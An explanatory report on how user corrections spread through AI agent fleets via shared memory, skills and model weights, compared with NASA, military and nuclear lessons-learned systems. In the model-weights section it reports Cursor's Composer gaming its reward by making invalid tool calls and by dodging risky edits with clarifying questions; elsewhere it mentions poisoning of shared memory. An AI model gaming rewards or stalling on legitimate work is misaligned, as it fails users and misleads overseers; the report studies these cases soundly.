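# Spreading user corrections across fleets of AI agents, and the risk of spreading local mistakes

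## Corrections, agent fleets and lessons-learned systems

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user, for example by searching, writing code or sending messages. Many copies of an agent usually run at once for different people, and copies that share a model, instructions or memory make up a fleet. Fleets have grown large. Meta opened its personal agent, Muse, to the public on September 8, 2026, and by October 21 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up and a quarter of them used it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse browses the web, sends email, books travel and shops, with an average purchase of over $200, so its mistakes can cost people money.

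A correction is anything a user says or does that tells an agent its output was wrong or unwanted, from an explicit rule to a thumbs-down. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, distinguishes users who supply missing information or redirect the work, users who refuse or undo it, and users who report that the result is broken. An agent can learn from a refusal that something is wrong, but not what would be right. Some corrections are easy to miss. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026), a paper on how agents can retain what users teach them, gives the example of a user who mentions in passing that amounts of money should carry a dollar symbol. It also counts a user who has the agent produce the output again without saying why.

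The company that runs the agent can keep a correction for the person who gave it (the source user), share it with that person's team, or apply it to every copy of the agent. It can share a correction more widely through shared memory, meaning stored text, records or code that agents serving different users can read. It can also use preference training, which changes a model's weights so that the model produces more of what users rated well and less of what they rated badly. Either way, the correction affects the tasks of later users, who did not give it and may not know it exists.

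### The clerk's three corrections

Suppose an accounts clerk at a small firm uses an agent to check invoices and draft orders. The clerk tells it that the total on one invoice omits tax, that orders above 500 need a signature at this firm, and that it should keep its answers to one line. The clerk is honest, and each correction is right for the clerk's own work. But the first is a fact, the second a local rule and the third a personal preference, and they should not all spread equally far to other agents. Four questions help distinguish these kinds of correction.

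The clerk may have misread the invoice, and anyone holding it can check the remark about tax, but agents do not always check. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says, in agents that keep notes between conversations. With users' claims saved in their notes, agents built on two different programs failed 35.3% and 36.5% of follow-up tasks. Retracting the claim in conversation barely helped. On follow-ups in the same subject area, failures fell from 36.3% to 33.6% in one program and from 37.9% to 35.1% in the other. Using two turns to edit the notes worked better, reducing overall failures to 29.9% and 30.9%. If the clerk is wrong about the tax and says so an hour later, the mistake may well remain in the agent's notes.

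The scope of a correction is the set of users, tasks and conditions in which it holds. In the rule about signatures, only the word "here" indicates the scope, and an agent can easily lose such a word when it condenses a remark into a rule. Another firm may set its limit at 5,000 or have no limit. Vahdat and Vaezipoor list lost qualifiers among the difficulties of generalizing from corrections, along with the ambiguity of whether a mistake on one subject has any bearing on the next. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for coding agents that leaves a rule inactive when its scope is unclear. A user's approval does not settle the scope either. Zhang and Lin (2026) point out in *After the Fix* that someone who accepts a repaired piece of work vouches for that result, not for its reuse elsewhere.

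The clerk's remark about tax, as worded, applies to a single invoice and is useless to anybody else. To be worth sharing, it has to be made more general, for example as a rule to check whether a total includes tax. A careless generalization, such as "add tax to invoice totals", would be wrong for every invoice whose total already includes it.

One-line answers are a matter of preference, and the clerk has authority only over the answers the clerk reads. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, make the same distinction for employees who write code: a contributor's coding procedure may suit a colleague even when the contributor's naming convention does not. The signature rule is the firm's preference, which the clerk can report but presumably cannot change. Occasionally, an agent's memory records a preference that nobody expressed. *Knowing the User Is Not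 Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which the step that writes the memory recorded the assistant's own suggestion as the user's preference, although the user had never accepted it. In another case, the assistant offered to book campsites automatically, got no agreement, and later faced a booking with a $95 non-refundable deposit.

**Was it given in good faith?** The clerk has no reason to mislead the agent, but the agent can't tell that from the wording of the correction. Someone trying to get an order past the accounts department could tell the agent, in the same tone, that orders below 5,000 need no signature here. Deliberately supplying false feedback or memory entries to change how an agent behaves for others is called poisoning. Judging good faith requires provenance, the record of who supplied a correction, when, in what task and on what evidence. Vahdat and Vaezipoor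 want much of that record because even honest colleagues may correct the same behavior in opposite directions, for example by asking for different measures of revenue.

A correction can pass three of these tests and fail the other. The signature rule, for example, is true, honestly given and backed by the firm, but it is still wrong in a neighboring setting.

### Two opposite errors

An operator can also err by keeping a good correction local. The clerk's agent learns to look for missing tax, but an agent at another firm lets the same mistake through, and someone there has to discover it again. Soldiers are familiar with this problem. The fourth edition of NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) opens with the US Marine general James Mattis's view that there is no reason for troops to die in a fight when a lesson from the month before could have reached their commander in time for training.

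Hu and colleagues measured how much agents gain from shared experience. They divided recorded web-browsing tasks among 20 simulated users, then compared agents that could draw only on their own user's history with agents that could also read a shared pool. When the user's history held nothing from the website, the pool raised the rate of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points. The gain shrank to 1.3 points when the history covered about half of what was relevant, and disappeared when coverage was nearly full. The pool held procedures extracted from demonstrations rather than users' corrections, so the gains from sharing corrections may differ in size. They would probably follow the same pattern, because users who have not yet met a problem have the most to learn from others' experience.

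The opposite error is to spread a bad correction. Orders at a firm with no signature rule then wait for a signature that nobody there is supposed to give, and the staff can't know that the rule came from a clerk elsewhere. Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own, less reliable attempts. Correct steps fell by 5.9 points for agents using the shared pool and by 1.5 points for agents confined to their own user's history. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the confined agents had no experience of the website in question and so had less to mislead them. But the results fit the idea that poor material does more damage when it bears directly on the task.

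An error can also outlast the memory entry it came from. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty rule, then derives new rules from what it did, which carry the error forward.

The more a system guards against spreading mistakes, the more useful lessons it tends to lose. In a further test, Hu and colleagues varied how successful an attempt had to be to enter memory. Agents with shared memory did best at an intermediate threshold, because a stricter one kept out useful experience along with the bad.

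Simple arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Say a correction holds in a fraction *p* of the later tasks it reaches, saves an amount *b* in each of those, and costs *h* in each of the others. Spreading it pays when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, that is, when *p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

If applying the signature rule wrongly does as much harm as applying it rightly does good, the rule needs to hold in more than half of the tasks it reaches. If a wrong application does nine times as much harm, the rule needs to hold in more than 90% of them. Stating the rule's scope is usually the quickest way to increase the expected benefit. "At this firm, orders above 500 need a signature" reaches fewer tasks and holds in nearly all of them. The formula assumes that someone can estimate *p* beforehand, but a single correction from one user provides very little evidence for that estimate.

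### How lessons-learned systems work

Organizations faced this problem long before AI agents did. A lessons-learned system is a procedure and database for recording what is learned in one place and applying it elsewhere. GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit of the space agency's lessons database by the investigative office of the US Congress, describes the usual stages of such a system.

The organization first collects lessons from accident reports, project critiques, written forms and meetings. Subject experts then verify each lesson, judging whether it is correct and whether it applies to one project, many projects or the whole organization. These are the questions of truth and scope from the clerk's office. Next, the organization stores the lesson in a searchable form and either sends it to people who may need it or leaves them to look it up. It can also distribute the lesson through training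 or by rewriting the relevant procedure.

GAO's list ends there, though GAO adds that lessons do little good unless people use them. Other writers treat applying a lesson as a separate stage. According to an earlier edition of NATO's handbook, people have only identified a lesson, not learned it, until something changes as a result. Under the procedure in NATO's *Lessons Learned*, commanders who approve a lesson also assign a specific body to plan how to act on it. Weber, Aha and Muñoz-Ávila argue in *An Intelligent Lessons Learned Process* that many organizations' processes cover everything from collection to dissemination but do not deal effectively with reuse. They propose writing the conditions for reuse into the lesson itself.

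Weber, Aha and colleagues, who worked with US military planners, give an example of such a lesson in *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (2000). When forces evacuate civilians through a commercial airport, the sudden military traffic overloads the local air traffic controllers, so the evacuation force should bring its own. A separate field in the entry records the context: an evacuation airfield, a rapid build-up of military flights, and a civilian airport pressed into military use. A planner whose base is already a military airfield can see from this field that the advice doesn't apply. The clerk's rule about signatures would need the same kind of field.

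The comparison with agent fleets is fair because the task is the same. Someone learns something in one setting, and an organization has to decide whether people who were not there should act on it. Organizations can also make both errors, and for some of them a long public record of audits and accident investigations shows how often they did. Research on agents that share what users taught them is still very new.

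### Limits of the comparison

The biggest difference is who receives the lesson. Weber, Aha and colleagues found that most military databases of the time left readers to find lessons themselves. Readers needed time to search, and had to know where to look, how to use the software and how to interpret the entry correctly. The researchers' interviews suggested that most potential users thought these databases useless. They proposed a system that would show planners lessons during planning, though planners could still follow the advice, follow part of it or ignore it.

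Agents are less likely than people to ignore stored lessons. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports an "experience-following property" in agents with memory, meaning that they tend to repeat what their stored records contain, and errors in those records propagate. A shared store multiplies this effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns that corrupt entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. When people neglect a lessons-learned database, good lessons go unused, but the neglect also crudely filters out bad ones, and a manager who disregards advice from another project is sometimes right to. A fleet that shares freely loses this filter, so the risk of spreading mistakes grows relative to the risk of leaving good lessons unused.

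Agents do not always follow the corrections in their memory. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 checks drawn from real users' corrections. The models complied 31.6% of the time without access to the corrections, 42.5% when the corrections were retrieved through Mem0, a widely studied memory system, and 55.0% when given all the rules. Compliance reached 70.1% when the rules had an explicit scope and the agent's work was checked automatically. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report 95% on their own benchmark, after turning corrections into short commands and inserting each one just when the agent makes the decision it concerns. So a correction can reach a whole fleet immediately without agents following it consistently, though compliance is improving. Methods that make agents follow good corrections more reliably will presumably do the same for bad ones that get past the checks.

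The US joint forces' database held only 908 lessons when Weber, Aha and colleagues studied it. Each was described by 43 attributes, and officers wrote the underlying reports as part of their job. If 1% of Muse's daily users each corrected it once a day, it would receive about 25,000 corrections daily. That is too many for a panel of subject experts to read, so software has to do much of the verifying.

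The contributors also differ. NASA required a lesson to be significant, valid and applicable. It had no requirement that lessons be submitted in good faith, and hardly needed one, because the contributors were its own staff and contractors. An agent that takes corrections from the general public cannot assume the same honesty.

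## How a correction reaches other agents

Much of the demand for sharing corrections comes from companies whose agents serve their own staff. When one member of a team corrects an agent, the improvement disappears as soon as a colleague opens the same tool, according to *AI agents are learning on the job* (2026), a VentureBeat article. Mollick (2026) makes a similar complaint about whole companies in *The Organizational AI Gap*, arguing that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no organizational advantage.

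Vendors are selling ways to share what an AI agent learns from one person. VentureBeat reports that on Asana's work management platform, one person's correction applies to the whole team. Asana says coworkers benefit only from memories they have permission to see. Salesforce announced a shared memory for AI agents on December 3, 2026. In *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, Dotson (2026) describes how, with such a memory, a customer's remark to a sales agent about expanding into Europe could help a marketing agent plan a campaign.

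Kerner (2026) points out in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that once a team's agents draw on the same context, a wrong fact hurts the whole team. The blog post *your agents should learn for the organization* favors sharing but treats a correction only as a sign that something deserves a closer look, since it may reflect one team's preference or apply in only one scenario.

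A correction can reach other agents through shared memory, shared instructions or the model's weights. The channel largely determines how far a bad correction spreads and how hard it is to undo.

### Shared memory

A correction passes through shared memory in three steps: a write, a retrieval and a use. The write happens when the agent or a separate program turns the user's remark into text and saves it. The retrieval may happen weeks later, during somebody else's task, when the agent or its software picks out entries that seem relevant and adds them to what the model reads. The use is whatever the agent then does because of an entry, such as adding tax to a total.

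A stored correction has no effect if the agent never retrieves it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test but selected only six entries before seeing each task. Those six included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

In April 2026 Anthropic added memory stores to Managed Agents, its service for developers who build agents on its Claude models. A store is a collection of text files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the developer can attach up to eight stores when a session begins, and that each appears to the agent as a folder. A note in the agent's instructions describes each folder and gives its location. The agent reads and writes there with its usual file tools.

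When a clerk tells an invoice agent that orders above 500 need a signature, the agent may save that rule in a file in its memory store. Other agents can see the rule if the developer has attached the same store to their sessions. If the developer sells the agent to many firms and uses one store for all of them, agents at every firm can see the rule. Giving each firm a separate store keeps the rule within the clerk's firm.

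Anthropic recommends small stores with distinct purposes, such as one for each user and another for shared knowledge of the subject. Developers can make a store read-only, but an attached store accepts writes by default, so every session can add to a shared store unless the developer changes the setting.

Under the recommended arrangement, the clerk's preference for one-line answers goes into the clerk's own store and affects nobody else. The right place for the remark about tax is less obvious. If the agent puts it in a writable shared store without recording which invoice it concerned, other agents may apply it to invoices in general.

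Developers can trace and reverse such an entry, within limits. Every change to a file creates a new version, and Anthropic keeps versions for at least 30 days, even if the agent deletes the file. To roll back, developers retrieve an earlier version and write its text back into the store. They can also redact an old version, which removes its content but keeps the record of who made the change and when.

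When an agent writes to a store during a session, the log identifies the session, not the user who started it, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*. To find the clerk, the developer has to look up the session and work out who was using the agent. Restoring the old text also doesn't release any orders that agents held up while the wrong rule was in force.

Customers report large gains from these stores. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese internet company Rakuten says its agents make 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs, which processes documents, says verification is 30% faster. These self-reported figures don't separate what an agent gains from remembering its own work from what it gains from other users' corrections.

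A feature called dreaming makes the stores more like a lessons-learned system. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes it as a scheduled process that reviews sessions and stores for recurring mistakes and for preferences that a team shares. The developer can let the results take effect automatically or review them first. Dreaming could make the clerk's remark about tax more useful by combining it with similar remarks from others. But readers of the combined entry may struggle to tell whether it came from ten people or from one person ten times.

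### Shared instructions and skills

Microsoft's closed-loop learning turns remembered corrections into instructions that an organization's agent follows by default. It applies to a data entry tool for Power Apps, Microsoft's software for building business applications. The tool reads a document, such as a supplier's invoice, and fills in a form. Microsoft's *Work with Power Apps MCP Server* describes how the user sees the form beside the original document, corrects any errors and saves it. The user doesn't have to explain the changes.

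Microsoft's *Power Apps MCP server introduces closed-loop learning for enterprise agents* gives the example of an invoice with "UK" where the organization wants "United Kingdom". The system saves each user's edit as a memory and retrieves it for similar invoices. After a few such edits, the agent makes the change on its own. The agent also expands "USA", although nobody has corrected that abbreviation.

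The system periodically condenses these memories into general rules and writes them into the agent's instructions, so the agent can apply them without retrieving anything. Before adopting new instructions, the system runs them in parallel with the current ones on the same requests. Users see only the current version's results, while software scores both. If a statistical test shows that the new version is measurably better, the system automatically replaces the old one for the whole organization. The rules do not spread to other organizations.

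Microsoft tested the system in an offline simulation on 100 invoices from the UK Electoral Commission. The share of fields that users would have had to edit fell from 64% to 48%, and accuracy on country names rose from 11% to 78%. Microsoft's own results from this single customer show that an agent can learn one organization's conventions, but they don't show that those conventions would help anyone else.

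One rule the system learned was to enter an invoice's gross total, including tax. This generalizes the clerk's remark and is correct for the Electoral Commission. Microsoft counts it among "taste and preference gaps", and an accounts department that records totals without tax would need the opposite rule. The parallel test may not protect such a department, because if nine departments want tax included and one does not, the new instructions can reduce edits overall while making the tenth department's work worse.

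The signature rule suits this system well because both apply across the firm. The preference for one-line answers fits less well. Microsoft distinguishes personal preferences, such as "Call me Sarah", from corrections that should apply to everyone, but an edited form isn't labeled as one or the other. If several people shorten the agent's text, short answers could become the default for a colleague who needs the detail.

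Instructions can also take the form of skills, which are reusable packages that describe how to do a particular kind of task, including the steps, tools and constraints. Each skill usually has its own folder. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) notes that people can read skills, unlike knowledge in a model's weights. An agent sees a list of skills and opens one when the task needs it.

In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Alibaba that rewrites skills using the experience of many users. They argue that a single user rarely provides enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that works only for that user. When several people use the same skill and only some succeed, comparing their results helps show where the skill works.

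SkillClaw records each session, including the user's responses and any tool errors, and groups sessions by the skills they used. An AI agent then studies the successes and failures together and decides whether to revise a skill, create one or change nothing. At night the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes. Every agent receives the winning version the next day.

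The researchers simulated eight users for six days, and scores rose by between 6 and 12 percentage points in the four task categories they reported. The system proposed new or revised skills on 19 occasions, and the nightly test approved them on only 6. But some of the improvement may be luck. The entire gain in the safety category, from 24% to 32%, followed a night when the system retested existing skills without changing any. A rise in search tasks from 30.00% to 34.55% also followed such a night.

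A skill can easily absorb local facts. In a smaller test, the success rate for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100% once the skill contained details of the environment, such as where the file should go. These details help only on computers with the same setup. SkillClaw might detect that the clerk's signature rule is just as local if its records show which firm each session came from. A check for missing tax is more likely to help many users. The preference for one-line answers would probably have little effect, because the system selects skills for task success and stability.

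### Model weights

Preference training does not store a correction as text. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, trains its coding model on users' behavior. The method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a high numerical reward.

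Users do not supply the numbers themselves. The editor records how they respond to the model, Composer, and Cursor converts those responses into rewards. If a programmer keeps Composer's edit, for example, that suggests the edit was good, while an annoyed follow-up message suggests the opposite. In a simple textbook version of reinforcement learning, the change in the model's weights, Δ*θ*, is

Δ*θ* = (*η*/*N*) Σ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) ∇ log *π*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*).

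Here *N* is the number of interactions, *xᵢ* is the model's input in one of them, *yᵢ* is its response and *rᵢ* is the reward. The average reward is *r̄*, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. The final term is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The adjustment therefore makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

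The formula shows why a correction loses so much information in this channel. The user's objection becomes a low value of *r*, without any explanation that came with it, and contributes only one of *N* terms to a sum. Afterwards, nobody can find the clerk's rule in the weights or use them to identify the clerk.

Cursor's training cycle begins with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor calculates the rewards, adjusts the weights and tests whether the new version has become significantly worse at any task. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough for Cursor to train each version mostly on that version's own behavior. This makes the learning more reliable. Even so, the signal is noisy and progress requires large batches of data, so one person's correction has very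 little influence.

Cursor also ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Cursor reports that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response delays fell by 10.3%. These figures are averages across users, so they could hide groups for whom the model became worse.

Cursor's Composer model also learned to game its reward. Composer carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example containing an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

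In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but if the trend had continued, Composer would have edited code much less often. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with such tricks with real users than in a simulation, because people with work to finish are less forgiving, and that each attempt therefore serves as a bug report. This is plausible for obvious failures, but the reward calculated from users' behavior encouraged the problem with clarifying questions, and Cursor needed a separate measure to catch it. No user had asked Composer to avoid difficult edits, yet training could pass that habit to everyone who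 used the new version.

The clerk's three corrections would have different effects under this kind of training. The remark about tax might make the model slightly more likely to check for missing tax, or to add tax where it doesn't belong. The signature rule would lower the reward for unsigned orders at one firm while other firms continued to accept them. The model would tend to learn the more common practice unless it could see which firm it was working for. The preference for short answers could have the most influence, because it affects the clerk's reaction to almost every response, not just those about invoices. It would push the model towards shorter answers for people who never asked for them.

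Narrower training could reduce these conflicts. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and types of work, though an organization would still have to supply enough interactions for the model to learn from.

### Comparing the channels

| | Shared memory | Shared instructions and skills | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often available in the next session | After consolidation and testing; overnight in SkillClaw | About five hours per cycle at Cursor, but one correction has little effect |
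| Reach | Agents that can access the store and retrieve the entry | Agents that receive the instructions or open the skill | Everyone who uses the new version of the model |
| Inspection | Read the entry | Read the rule, though its evidence may be elsewhere | Test the model's behavior |
| Removal | Edit or delete the entry, then look for copies | Restore the earlier text and check what else depended on it | Return to earlier weights and lose other improvements, or train again |
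| Source user | Traceable if logs connect the entry to a person | Harder to identify once the system merges several corrections | Not identifiable from the weights; possible only through retained training records |

Lorica similarly describes external memory as easier to inspect, correct and roll back, while changes to weights may build more general skills. In one experiment it reports, training raised a small model's success rate on unseen puzzles from about 18% to 62% when two users shared the same learner. Part of that gain came from learning to use the agent framework rather than from better reasoning about the puzzles. Still, a store of past solutions might not have helped with new puzzles at all.

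These differences suggest that text is the safer place for a new correction. An operator can read "orders above 500 need a signature", notice that the firm's name is missing and add it. If the correction were trained into the weights, the operator would have to think to test orders at several firms, then work out why the model applied the rule at the wrong ones.

A correction can also pass from one channel to another. Microsoft's system produces shared instructions from individual memories, and a company could later train a model on sessions in which agents followed those instructions. Deleting the clerk's original entry would not necessarily remove a rule derived from it. *Always-On Agents* includes extending deletions to derived records among the properties such systems should preserve, but finds that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or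 recovering from errors.

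## What organizations did with the lessons they recorded

NASA, the US armed forces and the nuclear power industry have recorded lessons for decades, and auditors and accident investigators have examined what happened to those lessons.

### NASA's lessons database

NASA has run its Lessons Learned Information System, an online database for all its centers, since 1994. NASA tests whether new entries are significant, valid and applicable. GAO defines a lesson as significant if it has a real or assumed effect on operations, valid if it is factually correct, and applicable if it identifies a specific design, process or decision that makes failure less likely or reinforces a success. "Applicable" therefore means little more than that a reader could act on the lesson. Contributors don't have to say which projects a lesson does not fit, so the clerk's rule about signatures could pass the test.

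In 2002, staff at the contributor's center usually screened a lesson for relevance and sensitive information before NASA's safety office gave it a final review. The NASA inspector general's audit, *Review of NASA’s Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), describes a longer procedure that NASA introduced in 2005. A committee at each center validates the lesson, with help from a subject expert if necessary, and turns it into a recommendation. The center then clears the text with export control, patent, legal and public affairs officials. A manager at headquarters reviews it again before a curator adds it to the database.

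All these checks happen before a lesson enters the database. In 2002, according to GAO, NASA kept its 900 or so lessons indefinitely and did not review whether they were still current or relevant. The safety office counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson, so it could not tell which entries were worth keeping.

For its *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), GAO questioned all 192 NASA program and project managers and received 115 usable replies. Of those who replied, 27% had not known that NASA's lessons database existed, 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it, and 23% had submitted one in the previous two years. More than half said they found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

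Managers learned mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. Unlike a database, these let a listener ask whether the advice fits the project at hand. But they rarely spread lessons far, and managers knew the lessons of their own programs well but those of other centers poorly.

People neglected the database partly because they lacked time. An official told GAO that reading through it took about two weeks. Some managers also thought that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. In October 2002 NASA recorded the failure to add entries as a lesson in the database.

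Organizations did not always apply the lessons they recorded. After losing its 1992 Mars Observer mission, NASA concluded that spacecraft should transmit data on their condition during critical events. But the Mars Polar Lander, which cost $113 million, had no means of transmitting such data during its descent. NASA lost it in December 1999. Investigators could identify only a probable cause, a false signal from the unfolding legs that led the software to shut down the engines too early. Data from the descent would not have saved the lander, but would probably have made its loss easier to explain.

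### What NASA has done since

Ten years later, NASA OIG surveyed the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database, and 6 of those 16 described it as useful. Twelve had contributed to it. One manager's team had searched it and found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box."

Several managers said their projects were too unusual for them to learn much from others or teach others anything. One team built a series of satellites and applied the lessons from each to the next, but didn't enter them in the database because it thought they would be useless elsewhere. That judgment may have been sensible, but nobody outside the team could check it without seeing the lessons.

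NASA had also relaxed its rules. From 2007 it required managers to archive lessons only when a project closed. By then, the people who had made the early decisions might have left. More money did not produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide activities, and contributed 5. Both had followed the official procedure in full. The laboratory also had its own lessons process for all its projects, which may explain more of the difference than funding does.

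The most serious gap was probably that 6 of the 10 centers did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards. Engineers normally have to follow standards, so they would see lessons referenced there without having to remember to search a database.

NASA adopted a new knowledge policy in November 2013 and appointed chief knowledge officers across the agency. NASA's slides on the reform describe a twice-yearly selection of lessons from project reviews, accident investigations and the database. Senior "knowledge referees" choose the top 5% that apply broadly as candidates for policies, technical standards and training. This process addresses the gap, but the slides give no results. NASA now also treats applying a lesson as a separate stage, in which it updates processes, checklists, handbooks and formal policy.

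NASA's lessons database has grown to about 2,100 documents, according to the agency's *LLIS Data Instructions*, and employees can subscribe to updates on chosen topics. On NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2021), Michael Bell, who manages the lessons program, gives an example of the database's use. When a manager asked someone to justify a proposed project's high budget, that person returned within half an hour with links to earlier failures that the extra money was meant to keep from happening again. Bell says lack of time and reluctance to admit mistakes still stop people from contributing, problems that managers also complained of in 2001. In *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned*, he suggests using AI to search the database and a chatbot to recommend entries.

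The latest audit, NASA OIG's *NASA’s Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), covers standing review boards, the panels of independent experts who assess NASA's projects at major milestones. In its survey, 66% of respondents reported using lessons only occasionally or never before a review, and 59% reported collecting them only occasionally or never afterwards. About half of the written comments described a process that was informal or did not exist, and the other half described lessons that stayed in project files or local databases. The 2012 survey had different questions and respondents, so the two don't measure a trend, but the 2025 results suggest that the reforms of 2013 left much of the problem in place.

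NASA can rely less than before on experienced colleagues to fill the gap. It lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total (GAO, 2026), along with any knowledge they had not written down or passed on.

### The US military

The US Army set up its Center for Army Lessons Learned at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 1985. The Army had an advantage over NASA because its units fought mock battles at training centers, where observers could see whether mistakes recurred. GAO reported in 1986 that units were still having problems in many of the same areas as in 1981. The Army had objective data on their performance but had not been able to identify the causes of Army-wide problems and start correcting them.

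When fighting broke out in the Persian Gulf, Army officials tried to correct training weaknesses that could lead soldiers to fire on their own side. GAO's 1993 audit, *Army Training*, reports that the Army had identified most of these weaknesses two years earlier. The Army had no procedure for deciding which lessons were most urgent or for tracking whether its schools taught them. GAO's *Military Training* (1995) reports that the Marine Corps, the Air Force and the Navy were also missing earlier steps. They left significant information from exercises and operations out of their lessons programs and did not analyze what they had for recurring weaknesses.

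The armed forces now share the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, and the Joint Staff's procedure for it addresses several of these faults. Subject experts validate each observation. If it calls for a change, a named office is made responsible for it, and an evaluation in a later exercise or operation is meant to show whether the problem has gone away. On paper, this is the step the Army lacked in 1993, but naming an office does not give it the time or money to act.

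David Garvin's book *Learning in Action* (2000) describes a case in which the Army's center did affect what soldiers did. When US troops landed in Haiti in 1994, the center sent observers with them. The observers turned the situations they saw into training scenarios for the division that would take over, and that division later faced most of those situations. Conditions were unusually favorable. The second group was going to the same country on the same mission within months, so there was little doubt that the lessons would apply. The center also knew who needed the lessons and could deliver them through training those soldiers had to do anyway.

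### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry's best-known failure to pass on a lesson began on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio. The reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away through the steam generators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

Emergency pumps switched on to replace the lost water. Steam was forming in the reactor's cooling system and pushing water up into the pressurizer, a tank connected to it. The operators saw the water level in the tank rise, concluded that the system had plenty of water, and stopped the pumps. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, which is sound advice in normal operation but was dangerous with a valve stuck open. After about 20 minutes they realized what was wrong and closed a second valve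 to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event did not damage its core.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, proposed new guidance for operators in November 1977. In February 1978 a more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, warned that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He urged the company to tell the operators of its other reactors to keep the pumps running.

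In August 1978, the company's customer service staff wrote to another manager to ask whether operators who kept the pumps running might fill the whole system with water and damage it. The question was reasonable, but nobody gave them a clear answer, and the company sent no new instructions.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor of similar design at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater while running at 97% of full power. Its relief valve also stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They too saw the level in the pressurizer rise, and they cut back the emergency water. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

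President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), notes that Dunn had written his warning 13 months before the accident. It also criticizes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's federal regulator, which had collected a great deal of information about events at power plants but had no systematic way to check it for signs of a wider problem.

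Dunn was right, several people at the company had read the lesson, and one department was actively considering it. The difficulty was that the lesson contradicted an existing rule, and somebody with authority needed to decide when each should apply. No one had clear responsibility for that decision or a deadline for making it.

### The industry's screening system

Kemeny's commission recommended that the industry systematically collect and analyze operating experience from all its plants and quickly tell those affected. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which set up a shared program to do this. Plants report events to INPO, whose specialists screen them and analyze the few that matter to other plants. INPO issues recommendations to every plant about the most important ones.

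INPO also checks what plants do with its recommendations. Its teams visit each plant, examine the response and include it in an overall assessment. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO presented plants' ratings to the industry's assembled chief executives, so that the head of a poorly rated company faced embarrassment in front of the others. The executives had good reason to care about each other's plants, because another accident anywhere in the country could have turned the government or the public against all of them.

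The industry's record improved. A typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than two times a year by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because after Three Mile Island the regulator also imposed stricter rules, and the companies retrained their operators and redesigned their control rooms.

This system later fell short at Davis-Besse itself. In 2002, workers there found that boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Plants had known since the 1980s that such leaks could corrode steel, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had written to all of them about it. The commission's own task force concluded later that year that the plant, the industry and the commission had failed to review and follow up relevant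 experience from elsewhere. Davis-Besse had received the warning and had a program for dealing with such leaks, but its staff did not clean and inspect the lid properly, and neither INPO nor the commission noticed in time.

### Statistical studies of learning from failure

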